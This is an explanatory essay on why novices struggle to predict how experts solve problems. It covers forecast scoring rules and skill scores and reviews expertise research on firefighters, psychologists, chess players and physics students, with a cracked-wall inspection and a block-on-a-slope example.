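# Why novices struggle to predict how experts solve problems

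## What it means to predict how an expert will solve a problem

Predicting how an expert will solve a problem means saying, before the expert begins, what they will look at, which method they will choose and in what order they will act. People do this when they guess what a doctor will order or a lawyer will advise, and even someone with as many years of schooling as the expert may guess badly. Most of the evidence comes from psychologists who study expertise, while statisticians and weather forecasters worked out how to score predictions. The question also applies to AI systems that outperform the people who have to predict what the systems will do.

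Suppose two graduates of the same university, a historian and a structural engineer with fifteen years of inspection experience, are looking at a house with a diagonal crack running down from a window. A neighbour asks the historian what the engineer will do, and he predicts that she will have the crack filled and perhaps the footing underneath strengthened. Instead, she measures the crack, fixes a gauge across it to track its width over the coming months, lifts the drain covers, and asks how long the ash tree has stood so close to the wall.

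The house and the two graduates are fictional, but the engineer's conduct follows published practice. Ghale, in *Cracking and structural movement in Irish low rise residential masonry buildings*, starts with the age of the building, drainage defects, nearby trees, soil, past repairs and recent weather. The inspector then records the crack's width and pattern and works out whether the material shrank or the ground moved. Only then does the inspector assess the crack's severity, check whether it is still moving, and choose a response. *What causes cracks in walls?*, an advice page from the Institution of Structural Engineers, explains why the choice of repair has to wait. Filling the crack may be enough if the movement has stopped and someone has mended the leaking drain that caused it, but continuing movement may require underpinning, which rests the house's weight on stable soil. STRUCTURE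 magazine's *Repair, Defer or Do Nothing* describes a hundred-year-old apartment building whose engineer took readings every six to twelve months for more than two years, and lists the case as an example of "No Action".

A domain is a field of problems with its own facts, methods and cases, such as cracked masonry, mechanics or chess. An expert is someone who reliably performs well in a domain after long experience in it. A novice has little experience in the domain, whatever their education or intelligence, so the historian is a novice in front of this wall and may be an expert in an archive. He and the engineer share a general education, which is schooling that belongs to no single domain, such as close reading, some mathematics and practice in following an argument. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000), a survey of research on learning, concludes that experts differ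 from novices in having extensive knowledge that changes what they notice, not simply in general strategies or in general abilities such as memory and intelligence.

A solution strategy consists of what someone attends to in a problem, which method they choose, and the order of their steps. The historian got all three wrong. He attended to the crack and overlooked the drains, chose repair over measurement, and put the remedy first.

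### Five abilities that come apart

Solving the problem means inspecting the wall and reaching a sound diagnosis, while predicting the expert's action means saying beforehand that she will attach a gauge. A landlord who has watched engineers visit four cracked houses might confidently predict the gauge without knowing how to interpret a reading. Being able to solve the problem doesn't guarantee that someone can predict what another expert will do either, because experts differ. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, had a panel of experienced people rank the options in the same emergency scenarios. Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, report that the panel sometimes disagreed, and that Hintze recorded a minority view when he couldn't resolve the difference.

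Predicting the outcome means forecasting the result without saying how the expert will reach it. For example, a historian may correctly predict that a house will be sound in five years with a particular engineer in charge, but be wrong about every step she takes.

Suppose someone hands him two reports, one proposing gauges and a drain survey and the other immediate underpinning, and he picks the better one. Recognising a good solution is another distinct skill, because he didn't have to think of using gauges himself.

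Finally, a novice may find the solution obvious only after seeing it. When the engineer explains that there is little sense in filling a crack that may open again, the historian feels, perhaps sincerely, that anyone would have measured first. But he felt this only after learning the answer, so it is no evidence that he would have predicted she would use a gauge. To show that, he would have needed to write down his prediction before she opened her toolbox.

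### How to score a prediction

The simplest score is the match rate, the share of cases in which the expert takes the predicted action. If the historian visits 40 houses and correctly predicts the engineer's first step at 12 of them, his match rate is 30%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) notes that meteorologists call this measure the "success rate".

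Whether 30% is good depends on what a less informed guesser would score. If there were 20 equally likely options, blind guessing would be right 5% of the time, and 30% would be impressive. But options are rarely equally likely. If the engineer began with a gauge at 28 of the 40 houses, somebody could score 70% without looking at any walls by writing "gauge" every time.

Gneiting and Raftery describe the correction that atmospheric scientists use, the skill score:

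skill = (forecaster's score − reference score) ÷ (perfect score − reference score)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, the reference strategy scores 0, and anyone worse than the reference scores below 0. Against blind guessing among 20 options, the historian's skill is (30 − 5) ÷ (100 − 5), or about 0.26. Against always writing "gauge", it is (30 − 70) ÷ (100 − 70), or about −1.33. The same 12 correct answers can show skill or a lack of it depending on the baseline, so a match rate without one reveals very little.

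A match rate also doesn't measure confidence. Suppose two more lay forecasters, A and B, each spread their probability over four possible first steps, and both rate repair the most likely. The engineer instead monitors the crack and checks the drains and trees. Both forecasts count as misses, no matter how much probability each forecaster gave to what the engineer did.

| | A | B | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
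| Repair at once | 70% | 45% | 25% |
| Prop up the wall | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| Dig down to the foundations | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Monitor, check drains and trees (what happened) | 5% | 40% | 25% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 3.00 | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| Brier penalty | 1.43 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines both penalties, and lower is better for each. The logarithmic penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the step the engineer took. The Brier penalty in the table is the sum of the squared gaps between each stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for the step the engineer took and 0 for the others. On both measures, A did worse than someone who knew nothing and spread the probability evenly, while B did better. B had a fair idea that engineers sometimes wait and watch, and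 the match rate doesn't measure that knowledge.

Averaging the probability that each forecaster gave to the right answer rewards forecasters for overstating their confidence. A forecaster who believes that one step has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance can expect an average of 0.52 by reporting those beliefs (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4), but 0.60 by claiming certainty in the more likely step. The logarithmic and Brier rules are "strictly proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even on unlimited data, so the choice of rule needs a reason.

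Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives no probability to the step the expert takes receives an infinite penalty. A novice who has never heard of crack gauges runs a real risk of this, and the usual protection is to reserve some probability for steps not on the list.

Whatever the scoring rule, forecasters need to be scored on the same cases, with options described at a fixed level of detail. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations mix up the forecaster's skill with how predictable the situations were. For example, an engineer has few choices when a burst drain lies directly under the crack, so anyone who forecasts only such houses will look skilled. The level of detail matters because "she will investigate before repairing" is far easier to get right than "she will fix a gauge and read it monthly", so a researcher can raise or lower the match rate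 just by rewording the options.

### Direct and indirect evidence

Very little research on expertise scores predictions in this way. Most of it compares how experts and novices solve problems. In work summarised by the National Research Council, researchers asked physicists and college students to describe how they would approach physics problems. The physicists usually named the law that applied and explained why it applied, while the students mostly named equations and described how they would manipulate them. This is good evidence that the two groups solve problems differently, but the students were describing their own approach, so we can't tell from their answers what they would have said about the physicists' approach.

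To conclude that novices cannot predict experts because they solve problems differently, we must also assume that novices base their predictions on how they would solve the problem themselves. If the historian predicts what the engineer will do about the crack by asking what he would do himself, any difference between their methods becomes an error in his prediction. But if he has learned that engineers tend to take measurements for a year, the difference in method doesn't make his prediction wrong.

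If that premise holds, studies comparing novices and experts can suggest how large the error would be. *Persuasion with Limited Sight*, a study of players of a board game, compares the plan novices chose most often with the plan experts chose most often. The two differed in 47.5% of the test situations. Building a settlement was the experts' favourite in 23 situations but the novices' in only 11, while a development card was the novices' favourite in 12 and the experts' in one. A novice who always predicted the novices' favourite would therefore be wrong about the experts' favourite in nearly half of the situations. This estimate depends on the premise, because the players chose their own plans rather than predicting experts' choices.

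*Deciding to simulate* (Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth, 2026) suggests that the assumption is partly true. Participants first chose repeatedly between a small certain payoff and a gamble on a larger one. One group saw mostly gambles with a high chance of winning and the other saw mostly gambles with a low chance, which should make middling gambles look worse to the first group and better to the second. Both groups then predicted other people's choices among middling gambles. When the other person was an average stranger or disliked risk, the group used to poor gambles predicted more risk-taking than the group used to good ones, which suggests that participants were relying on their own, newly biased judgement. When the other person liked risk, the difference disappeared, and participants' own risk-taking no longer correlated with their predictions.

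The hypothetical people in this experiment differed in taste, not in skill. Still, the exception complicates the inference about experts. If people stop consulting their own judgement when the other person seems unlike them in certain ways, telling them that someone is an expert might have the same effect. *Can taking the perspective of an expert debias human decisions?* gives some reason to think so. Participants who took an expert's perspective on risky choices became more cautious, so they weren't just answering as themselves. Their choices also moved further from expected value (each payoff multiplied by its probability), the study's benchmark. They seem to have had an idea of how experts behave that differed from their own habits. If such an idea is inaccurate, novices could mispredict experts even when they aren't projecting their own method.

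A direct test would have novices forecast the steps an expert will take. Several experts would work separately through the same set of problems while observers recorded each step as it happened. Relying on the experts' own explanations would be risky, since the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) notes that the rationale for a performance may be implicit even for the expert. Novices with a comparable general education would see each problem as the experts first saw it and assign probabilities to the possible next steps, including a catch-all for any step not listed. They would have to be asked what this expert will do, since asking what an expert should do may draw a different answer. Part of this is easy to set up, as Białaszek, Bakun and colleagues (2016) show in *Standing in Your Peer’s Shoes Hurts Your Feats*, where lay people made choices involving risk and delay from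 the perspective of a peer, an expert or an entrepreneur.

Two comparison groups would make the scores interpretable. A group of other novices would solve the same problems themselves, which would show how far the forecasts just repeat what novices would do. A group of other experts would predict the panel's steps. If these experts correctly predict a colleague's next step only 60% of the time, a novice who does so 45% of the time is doing rather well.

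Hintze's firefighting study comes close to this design. His evaluation panel was 14 New York City officers with at least 15 years of service. The trainees were 29 New York State officers who had become lieutenants within the past year, so they were novices only compared with the panel. At set points in each scenario, they ranked a handful of options, such as actions to take or cues to watch, and Hintze scored how closely their rankings agreed with the panel's. Klein and Borders report that on the fourth and last scenario, trainees who had seen the panel's rankings and reasons after the earlier scenarios averaged 86.9, while those who had not averaged 73.6. These scores measure how similar the rankings were, not how often the lieutenants chose the panel's top option.

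The trainees were giving their own rankings, but Klein and Borders remark that they were eager to match the experts. By the fourth scenario, those with feedback may therefore have been partly predicting the panel's rankings and partly deciding for themselves, and the scores can't separate the two. The 15 officers without feedback had no panel answers to imitate. If Hintze had asked half of them to rank the options as they thought the panel would, comparing the two halves would have shown whether they could predict the experts better than by giving their own rankings.

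## What a shared general education does and does not provide

The lieutenants in Hintze's study at least shared a profession with the officers on his panel. The historian and the structural engineer share only their schooling. It is hard to tell how much that schooling helps, because the engineer has since learned about masonry, soil and drains, and has also practised tracing faults from their outward signs, as doctors and car mechanics do. Schunn and Anderson point out in *Acquiring Expertise in Science* that most comparisons of experts with novices do not separate knowledge of a field from skill at a task.

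Researchers can separate the effects of practice and knowledge of the field by studying task experts, who are skilled at the same kind of work in another field. If task experts handle a problem as domain experts do, who know the problem's own field, then their practice has carried over, but if they handle it as novices do, practice was not enough without knowledge of the field.

*The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) describes a 1983 study by Voss, Tyler and Yengo that used this design. Participants had to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and needed to raise crop productivity, which had been low for several years. Some were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, and others were political scientists who specialised elsewhere, such as Latin America. The rest were undergraduates taking a course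 on Soviet domestic policy and chemistry professors.

Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what sort of problem they faced, then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists and the undergraduates spent little time on this and proposed many concrete solutions. Only the Soviet specialists defended their proposals with long chains of argument; everyone else's were short. A political scientist who knew little about the Soviet Union therefore structured an answer much as a specialist did, but gave much less support for it.

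The chemists had far more education than the undergraduates but performed no differently. This is the most direct evidence here that general education doesn't close the gap. However, the undergraduates were studying Soviet policy at the time, so they may have known more about the subject than the chemists did, which could have hidden some benefit of the chemists' training. Schunn and Anderson also suggest that the chemists may have had the right skills but lacked the knowledge to use them on this problem. Whether they lacked the skill of analysing the problem or only the knowledge to apply it, a chemist who predicted the Soviet specialist's approach from his own would expect a long list of practical remedies.

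### What people trained in the same kind of work share

Political scientists who study different countries have a good deal in common, and so do psychologists who study different parts of the mind. Jan Maarten Schraagen asked 19 people to think aloud as they designed a study for the manufacturer of Coca-Cola. The manufacturer had received complaints that the drink no longer tasted as good, and wanted to know exactly what people taste when they drink it, compared with Pepsi and a house brand.

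The participants in Schraagen's *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise* (1990) included four domain experts, who had spent at least ten years designing experiments on taste and the other senses. Three task experts, whom Schraagen calls "design experts", had spent at least ten years designing experiments in other areas. Three graduate students had designed three or four experiments each, and nine undergraduates had designed only one or two.

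Schraagen divided the work into four stages: understanding the problem, choosing a type of study, filling in the details, and guarding against anything that might distort the results. He then tracked the order in which each group moved between them. In an orderly design process, people move only between neighbouring stages, so they don't jump straight from reading the problem to the details. Both groups of experts fitted this pattern, but the undergraduates' moves looked no different from nearly random ones.

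Everyday familiarity with cola gave the undergraduates plenty to say about the topic but no feeling for the task. They knew, for instance, that a soft drink's image matters, but they had no plan for a study that could use this knowledge. Many thought of the "Pepsi challenge", a television commercial, which misled them because it was about which cola people prefer, while the manufacturer wanted a description of the taste.

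Schunn and Anderson examined many more skills. They asked participants to find out which of two theories, if either, explained the spacing effect. This is the finding that people remember material better when they spread out their study sessions than when they bunch them together. According to the first theory, a memory becomes attached to the surroundings and mood in which it forms. Spaced sessions attach it to more varied contexts, so one of these is more likely to match the context of the test. According to the second, the mind adjusts its rate of forgetting to the gaps between encounters with something, and remembers things longer when they recur after long gaps.

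Participants designed experiments in a simulated laboratory with six variables and almost 400,000 possible settings. They had up to 40 minutes and saw the results of each experiment before designing the next. The domain experts were four psychologists who studied memory, and the task experts were six social and developmental psychologists. The two groups had published about the same number of journal articles (41 and 36 on average), but the memory researchers averaged 20 publications on memory and the others 1.5. The 30 undergraduates studied a range of subjects at Carnegie Mellon University, and Schunn and Anderson split them by scores on a standard mathematics test to see whether ability could explain any differences.

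| | Memory researchers (4) | Other psychologists (6) | Undergraduates, higher maths scores (14) | Undergraduates, lower maths scores (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories while designing an experiment | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Average rate of breaking three rules for choosing sensible values | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Based a conclusion about a theory on opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
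| Correctly reported the effects of single variables | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
| Ran an experiment with every score above 90% or every score below 10% | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |
| Average number of experiments run | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

In the first three rows, the two groups of psychologists look alike and very different from the undergraduates. Every expert used the theories to decide what to test. Undergraduates who didn't mention the theories mostly varied the number of times people studied the list. That variable had the least bearing on either theory and was at the top left of the screen.

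General ability doesn't explain much of this. Across all ten general skills, the students with higher maths scores did only slightly better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These students were much more likely to mention the theories, though, so ability may have helped them see what the task was for.

The undergraduates shared some skills with the experts. They could usually see from a table what effect a single variable had, and differences between the groups on that measure were not statistically significant. They had much more trouble when the effect of one variable depended on the value of another, and as a group they couldn't tell such effects from noise. *General and Specific Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, a conference version of the research, concludes that some general skills are not confined to scientists.

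Schunn and Anderson gave the same problem to 22 psychology undergraduates who had not yet taken a research methods course and 41 who had just finished one. The courses did not explicitly teach many of the experts' general skills, and even the most basic skills improved only modestly. Experts in a kind of work seem to share habits that even a degree in the subject often doesn't provide, so two people with similar degrees but different careers may not both have them.

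### What the specialist adds

In the cola study, the taste specialists spent longer than anyone else questioning the problem. They made an average of 10.5 remarks about it before starting on a design, compared with 5.7 for the design experts. One doubted that the complaints were about taste. He suggested that the raw materials might have changed, that detergent might be left in the bottles, or that the advertising was poor. Another wondered whether the price had risen too far, or whether the people who grew up on cola were switching to other drinks as they got older.

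The design experts knew which difficulties to expect, but not always how specialists dealt with them. One saw that the taste of the first drink might affect the taste of the second. He didn't know whether the taster should eat some bread, wait a minute or drink something neutral, and remarked that he was no expert in that area. He could have predicted that a taste specialist would do something to prevent this, but not which of these things the specialist would do.

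Together, such gaps in knowledge weakened the design experts' plans. In Schunn and Anderson's summary of the study, other specialists rated the domain experts' designs much more highly than the design experts', which were logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons. *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (Schraagen, 1993) concludes that when experts face an unfamiliar problem, they keep the form of their reasoning but its content suffers.

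An expert's personal history can also determine which method they choose. One design expert had recently studied how people perceive highways, and he proposed the same basic approach for the colas, using ratings to build a map of how similar things seem. A second design expert remembered the highway research and said he would ask this colleague how he had done it. Someone who knew about the first expert's recent work might have guessed his choice, but general knowledge of psychology would have helped much less.

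Even the form of the reasoning differed in part. Design experts often ran through the procedure in their heads and stopped when they noticed a flaw, about 3.3 times each, while taste specialists averaged 0.5. These counts, from Schraagen's 1990 report, don't support Schunn and Anderson's description of the habit as one that both kinds of expert shared. Schraagen's explanation is that the specialists already had standard methods for taste studies, so they had little need to proceed tentatively. A design expert who expected a specialist to work through the difficulties as he did would have been wrong about the process as well as the details.

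The memory researchers' choices differed from the other psychologists' for similar reasons. They varied the type of memory test more often, because they knew that many results change when people complete word fragments instead of recalling a list. An outsider would see no obvious link between the type of test and either theory. The memory researchers also always chose gaps between study sessions in the same range as the delay before the test, where one of the theories makes important predictions. Participants in every other group often did not.

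Applying a general rule could even lead someone to predict the wrong kind of experiment. Researchers learn to keep experiments simple, and the social and developmental psychologists did. The memory researchers ran fewer and more complicated experiments, apparently because they could cope with the complexity.

Schunn and Anderson also compared which variables each group chose to vary in its first experiment. This is the closest their study comes to showing how well one group's choices would predict another's. The choices of the two expert groups correlated at 0.52, where 1 would mean that the groups favoured the variables in exactly the same pattern. The choices of the undergraduates who mentioned the theories correlated with those of the memory researchers at 0.58. With only six variables, neither figure is reliable, and the difference between them is not meaningful. Still, the two expert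 groups did not make the same opening choices, even though their general habits were nearly the same.

### What such small groups can show

The experts' advantage over the undergraduates in general skills is unlikely to be due to chance. Even when the experts are compared with only the higher-scoring students, the p-value is below 0.0001, meaning that if the groups did not differ, a gap at least this large would appear in fewer than 1 in 10,000 studies.

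The comparison between four memory researchers and six other psychologists is much weaker. Suppose all four memory researchers had some habit and only three of the other six did. Fisher's exact test, which Schunn and Anderson used for yes-or-no measures, would give a p-value of 0.20 for this large difference. That would not meet even their relaxed cut-off, which they had changed from 0.05 to anything below 0.2 because their groups were so small. When they report that the two kinds of expert did not differ on some general skill, they may have had too few experts to detect a difference.

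Four people are also weak evidence that memory researchers never choose gaps and delays in different ranges. If half of all memory researchers sometimes did, one in sixteen samples of four would still include nobody who did. Combining the measures helps somewhat. The two expert groups performed almost equally across ten general skills (p > 0.8), while the memory researchers did much better than the other groups across three skills specific to memory research (p < 0.04).

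Schraagen had even fewer experts, and no second person checked his coding of their remarks. His results and Schunn and Anderson's support each other because they show the same division between general form and particular content on different problems. But both studies used psychologists designing psychology experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if one had used, say, surgeons.

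In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009) tested expert chess players of similar overall strength who specialised in different openings, the well-studied sequences of moves that begin a game. On positions from their own speciality, players performed about as well as players one standard deviation stronger, which is roughly the gap between the middle of a field and its top sixth.

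Bilalić and colleagues report that the players also looked further ahead along fewer lines of play when the position came from their speciality, and considered more lines in less depth when it didn't. The researchers conclude that how an expert tackles a problem depends more on familiarity with that type of problem than on general-purpose strategies. All these players were experts in the same game, so even a fellow expert trying to predict one of them would need to know which positions that player knew well.

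The number of options specialists consider varies between fields. In the Soviet study, the political scientists proposed fewer solutions than the chemists, but in the cola study, the taste specialists proposed 4.2 solutions on average and the undergraduates only one. A graduate who had learned from politics or chess that specialists consider few options would have made the wrong prediction about the cola study.

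### Evidence that skills transfer between sciences

Researchers disagree about how much of their advantage experts keep outside their own field. Dinsmore et al., in the *Journal of Expertise*, contrast the hope that experts become "intelligent novices", who can draw on what they know to do well, with Voss's view that they lose their advantage.

The best evidence for the first view comes from a later study by Anthony Harrison and Schunn, *The transfer of logically general scientific reasoning skills* (2004). They argue that the earlier studies chose their fields badly. Schraagen's experts were all psychologists, as were Schunn and Anderson's, so the supposedly unfamiliar problem may have been familiar enough to remind them of the right methods. Voss and his colleagues, by contrast, gave chemists a problem that wasn't scientific in the usual sense, and the chemists may not have seen that their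 training applied.

Harrison and Schunn recruited 11 graduate students in biology, 17 in industrial and organisational psychology, and 33 undergraduates, and gave everyone two problems with the same underlying structure. Participants had to find out how water temperature, acidity and four other factors affected the growth of a bacterium that causes sores on fish, and how six characteristics of managers affected the objectivity of their staff appraisals. Each graduate student therefore worked on one problem from their own field and one from a distant field.

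The graduate students did about equally well inside and outside their own field. They explored a wider range of values than the undergraduates, took longer notes and drew more accurate conclusions. They also came closer to changing one variable at a time, which makes it possible to tell what caused a result. On average, they changed 1.23 variables from one experiment to the next, against 1.42 for the undergraduates. Harrison and Schunn found no significant difference on any of these measures between the graduate students' work in their own field and their work outside it. The graduate students had higher test scores than the undergraduates, but Harrison and Schunn found no effect of test scores on performance.

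This is good evidence against the idea that experts become ordinary novices as soon as they leave their field. A larger study might still find some loss, especially with established scientists, who have more specialised knowledge to lose than students do. Harrison and Schunn deliberately reversed the effect of one variable from what theory predicts, and they suspect that established experts would have shown a bigger difference on that variable.

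More importantly for prediction, the software gave everybody the same six variables, so the psychologists didn't have to think of acidity as something that might affect bacteria, and the biologists didn't have to work out which qualities of a manager might matter. The historian's mistake was that he never thought of the drains. If someone had handed him a list of crack width, drains, trees and soil, he too might have gone through it sensibly. Harrison and Schunn show that scientists can carry a method of investigation into another science, but they may still have little idea what a scientist in that field would choose to investigate.

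### What a fellow graduate can predict

None of these researchers asked anyone to predict an expert, but graduates who start from their own methods should be able to predict the general form of an expert's work if they were trained in similar methods. A biologist can expect a psychologist to decide what question an experiment must answer before choosing the details, to change as little as possible at a time, and to change her mind if the results contradict her. A chemist may not be able to predict even this much about a political scientist. Many of the undergraduates in Schunn and Anderson's study would probably have struggled too, since they didn't use the theories they were supposed to be testing. A shared degree is therefore a poor guide to how much someone can predict, and experience of the same kind of work is a better one.

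An expert's particular choice usually depends on facts that aren't in the problem, such as how long a taste stays in the mouth or which memory tests give different results. Two people who use the same general method but know different facts will choose differently, and careful reasoning from the problem won't supply the missing facts. Specialists also see more in the problem, because their knowledge lets them group its details into familiar patterns and recognize the principle that governs it.

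The historian could have predicted from his own work that the engineer would investigate before repairing, because he finds out where a document came from before dating it. But nothing in his archival work would have led him to ask about the ash tree.

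## How experts see a problem differently

The historian saw the ash tree as part of the garden, while the engineer saw it as a possible reason the ground under the wall had moved. Once she had thought of ground movement, she knew what to check next because she had learned the checks for that kind of fault.

Psychologists describe this as a series of steps. A solver first encodes the problem by picking out certain features and forming a mental picture from them. These features call to mind a category, such as "ground movement". The solver has learned a method for problems of that type, and the method determines what they do next. Someone who encodes different features will think of a different category and method, and can reach the wrong plan even if their reasoning from there is sound. The historian, for example, suggested filling the crack, which would have been fine if the crack had been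 the whole problem.

Most of the evidence for this account comes from physics, where researchers distinguish a problem's surface features from its deep structure. The surface features are the objects and wording in the problem, such as a pulley or a slope, and the deep structure is the principle that determines how to solve it, such as conservation of energy.

The steps can overlap. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, favour the view that people choose a tentative category early and use it to guide the rest of their reading. They cite an experiment in which college students recognised types of algebra problem very quickly. A student who heard "a river steamer", for instance, might expect a question about travelling upstream and downstream. An expert may therefore have a method in mind after a few words. A forecaster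 who guesses the wrong category will usually get the later steps wrong too.

### A block on a slope

Suppose a block starts from rest at the top of a frictionless slope that is 1.25 metres high and rises at 30 degrees. How fast is the block moving when it reaches the bottom?

One way to find out is to work with forces. A falling object accelerates at g = 9.8 m/s², but on a slope only part of gravity's pull acts along the surface:

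acceleration = g × sin 30° = 9.8 × 0.5 = 4.9 m/s²

The slope is 1.25 ÷ sin 30° = 2.5 metres long. When something starts from rest and its acceleration stays constant, the square of its final speed is twice the acceleration times the distance:

v² = 2 × 4.9 × 2.5 = 24.5, so v ≈ 4.95 m/s

The other way is to use conservation of energy. A block of mass m at height h has potential energy mgh, and without friction all of this has become energy of motion, ½mv², by the time the block reaches the bottom:

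mgh = ½mv², so v = √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.8 × 1.25) ≈ 4.95 m/s

The mass cancels out and the angle never comes in.

If the slope is curved instead of straight, with the same height, the energy calculation stays the same. But the acceleration now changes with the steepness, so the formula for constant acceleration no longer applies. Someone using forces would need calculus to add up their effect along the curve.

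A student who thinks of this as a slope problem will probably look for the angle and the acceleration, while a physicist who thinks of it as an energy problem will compare the energy at the top with the energy at the bottom. If the student predicts that the physicist will get 4.95 m/s on the straight slope, he will be right whichever method she uses. He may also be right if he predicts that she will use forces, because physicists sometimes do. On the curved slope, his usual formula fails, and a prediction based on it will probably fail too. A researcher who tested him only on straight slopes could easily overestimate how well he understood her.

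Problems with the same picture can also belong in different categories if they have different unknowns. Mason and Singh (2011), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, used two problems about a pair of frictionless slopes with the same height but different angles. One is to find the speed at the bottom, which follows directly from conservation of energy, and the other is to find the descent time, which requires the acceleration. The block above takes about 1.01 seconds to slide down. On a 60-degree slope of the same height, it would take about 0.58 seconds and reach the same speed.

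### How physicists and students sort problems

Chi and colleagues recruited eight advanced PhD students in physics as experts and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics as novices. Each person sorted 24 textbook problems on cards into groups according to how they would solve them. Nobody had pencil and paper, so they couldn't solve the problems first.

The physicists and undergraduates made about the same number of categories, averaging 8.4 and 8.6, and people in both groups made nearly the same piles when they sorted the cards a second time. The physicists took longer on the first sort, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

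The undergraduates and the physicists sorted the problems into very different piles. One problem was about a block on a 30-degree slope. Seven of the eight undergraduates put it with another problem about a block on a slope. Six of the eight physicists put it with a problem about a block and a spring, because conservation of energy solves both.

The table shows the four largest categories in each group. Eight people sorting 24 problems each made 192 placements per group.

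| Physicists' categories | Placements | Undergraduates' categories | Placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's second law (force = mass × acceleration) | 36 | Angular motion | 39 |
| Energy principles | 33 | Springs | 17 |
| Momentum principles | 30 | Inclined planes | 15 |
| Angular motion | 18 | Velocity and acceleration | 11 |

Chi and colleagues listed the 20 labels that at least two members of a group used. The physicists and undergraduates shared only five: angular motion, momentum, springs, centre of mass and work. These five covered 60 of the physicists' 192 placements, or 31%. If the undergraduates had assumed that physicists would use the same labels as they did, they could have predicted the correct label for at most about 31% of the placements.

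But the undergraduates sorted the cards their own way, and one who had just finished a semester of lectures on conservation laws might well have known that his lecturer would sort by those laws.

Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the same objects appeared with different principles. In two of them, a man lowers himself on a rope that passes over a pulley to a lighter block. One is to find the tension in the rope, which is a question about forces, and the other is to find how fast he hits the ground, which is easier to do with energy. An undergraduate sorted the new set mostly by objects, while a physics professor sorted all but one by the principle the researchers had in mind. A fourth-year physics student was in between, using principles but dividing the force problems into pulley, spring and slope problems. A graduate student, who counted as an expert, disagreed with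 the researchers about four of the 20 problems. Each of these results comes from one person, so they illustrate the pattern but add little evidence for it.

### From the category to the method

Sorting shows which category people think of, but not whether they associate a solution method with it. To test that, Chi and colleagues gave two experts and two novices three minutes per category label to say everything they could about such problems and how to solve them.

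For "inclined plane", experts and novices both talked about blocks, angles and friction, but the experts also said which laws to use and when. One expert said to use conservation of mechanical energy if the slope is frictionless. One novice said only that a frictionless slope makes the problem simpler, and the other would have used trigonometry to find the acceleration. All three noticed the lack of friction, but only the expert took it as a reason to use energy. However, both experts mentioned Newton's laws before energy, so it is reasonable for a student to expect a physicist to start with forces.

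The researchers also asked two physicists and two students with A grades in mechanics to state their "basic approach" to each of the 20 problems. The physicists named the laws they would apply and agreed with each other almost every time. One thought of a possible law after reading, on average, a fifth of the problem. The students either made very general remarks about relating one quantity to another or started writing equations.

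In one problem, a block falls onto a spring, and the solver has to find the spring's maximum compression. One physicist set the block's potential energy at the top equal to the energy stored in the spring at the bottom. One student set the force of gravity on the block equal to the force of the spring. His equation gives the compression at which the block could rest on the spring, but a moving block goes past that point. Even a block released from rest just as it touches the spring will compress it twice as far as he calculated.

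The student had not overlooked the important words. When another eight graduate students and eight undergraduates circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, the undergraduates circled nearly all the words that the graduate students did. But the graduate students inferred more from them, mentioning that a problem had a "before and after", or that no external forces acted, when the text didn't say so in those terms. So a student who saw a physicist underline "dropped" and "height" would still need to know what the physicist inferred from those words to predict how she would solve the problem.

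This is somewhat better evidence about prediction than the sorting results, because someone predicting an expert's solution would have to name the "basic approach". The students couldn't name one themselves in the physicists' terms, so they would probably have had trouble naming the physicists' approach. But there were only two students, and they might have done better with a list of laws to choose from.

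### What happened when others repeated the sorting task

The clear contrast that Chi and colleagues found has been hard to reproduce. Mason and Singh asked 180 students in a calculus-based physics course, 223 students in algebra-based courses, 21 graduate students and seven professors to sort 25 mechanics problems. They couldn't reuse the full original set because only the seven problems mentioned in the 1981 article had survived. One of the algebra-based classes sorted a set that included those seven.

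A category counted as good only if it named the principle behind the problems in it. When sorting the same problems, students in the calculus course placed 34.4% in good categories, and students in the algebra course placed 18.7%. Many of the graduate students, whom Chi and colleagues would have called experts, did no better than many students in the calculus course. The professors did much better than either group, and they were further ahead of the graduate students than the graduate students were of the calculus students.

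The students also used fewer categories based on surface features. Half of the eight undergraduates in 1981 had a category for inclined planes, compared with at most 24% of the class that sorted the surviving problems. None of the eight used Newton's second law as a category, but 22% of this class did, and 42% used an energy principle. Mason and Singh can't say for certain why, but their students were taking the course at the time, while the 1981 volunteers may have forgotten some of it, and most of the problems were different.

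In interviews, one student said he had put a problem under "friction", even though he knew that Newton's laws would solve it, because "force" seemed too vague a label. Some graduate students made similar comments. A student who chooses a superficial-looking label may therefore still know which method to use, in which case the small overlap in 1981 exaggerates how differently the two groups would have approached the problems. The professors sometimes named the wrong principle when they sorted quickly, and some of them corrected it when Mason and Singh asked them to think again or outline a solution.

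This means a student who assumes a physicist will think as he does will sometimes be right, especially if the physicist is a graduate student. How wrong his prediction is depends on both the student and the physicist.

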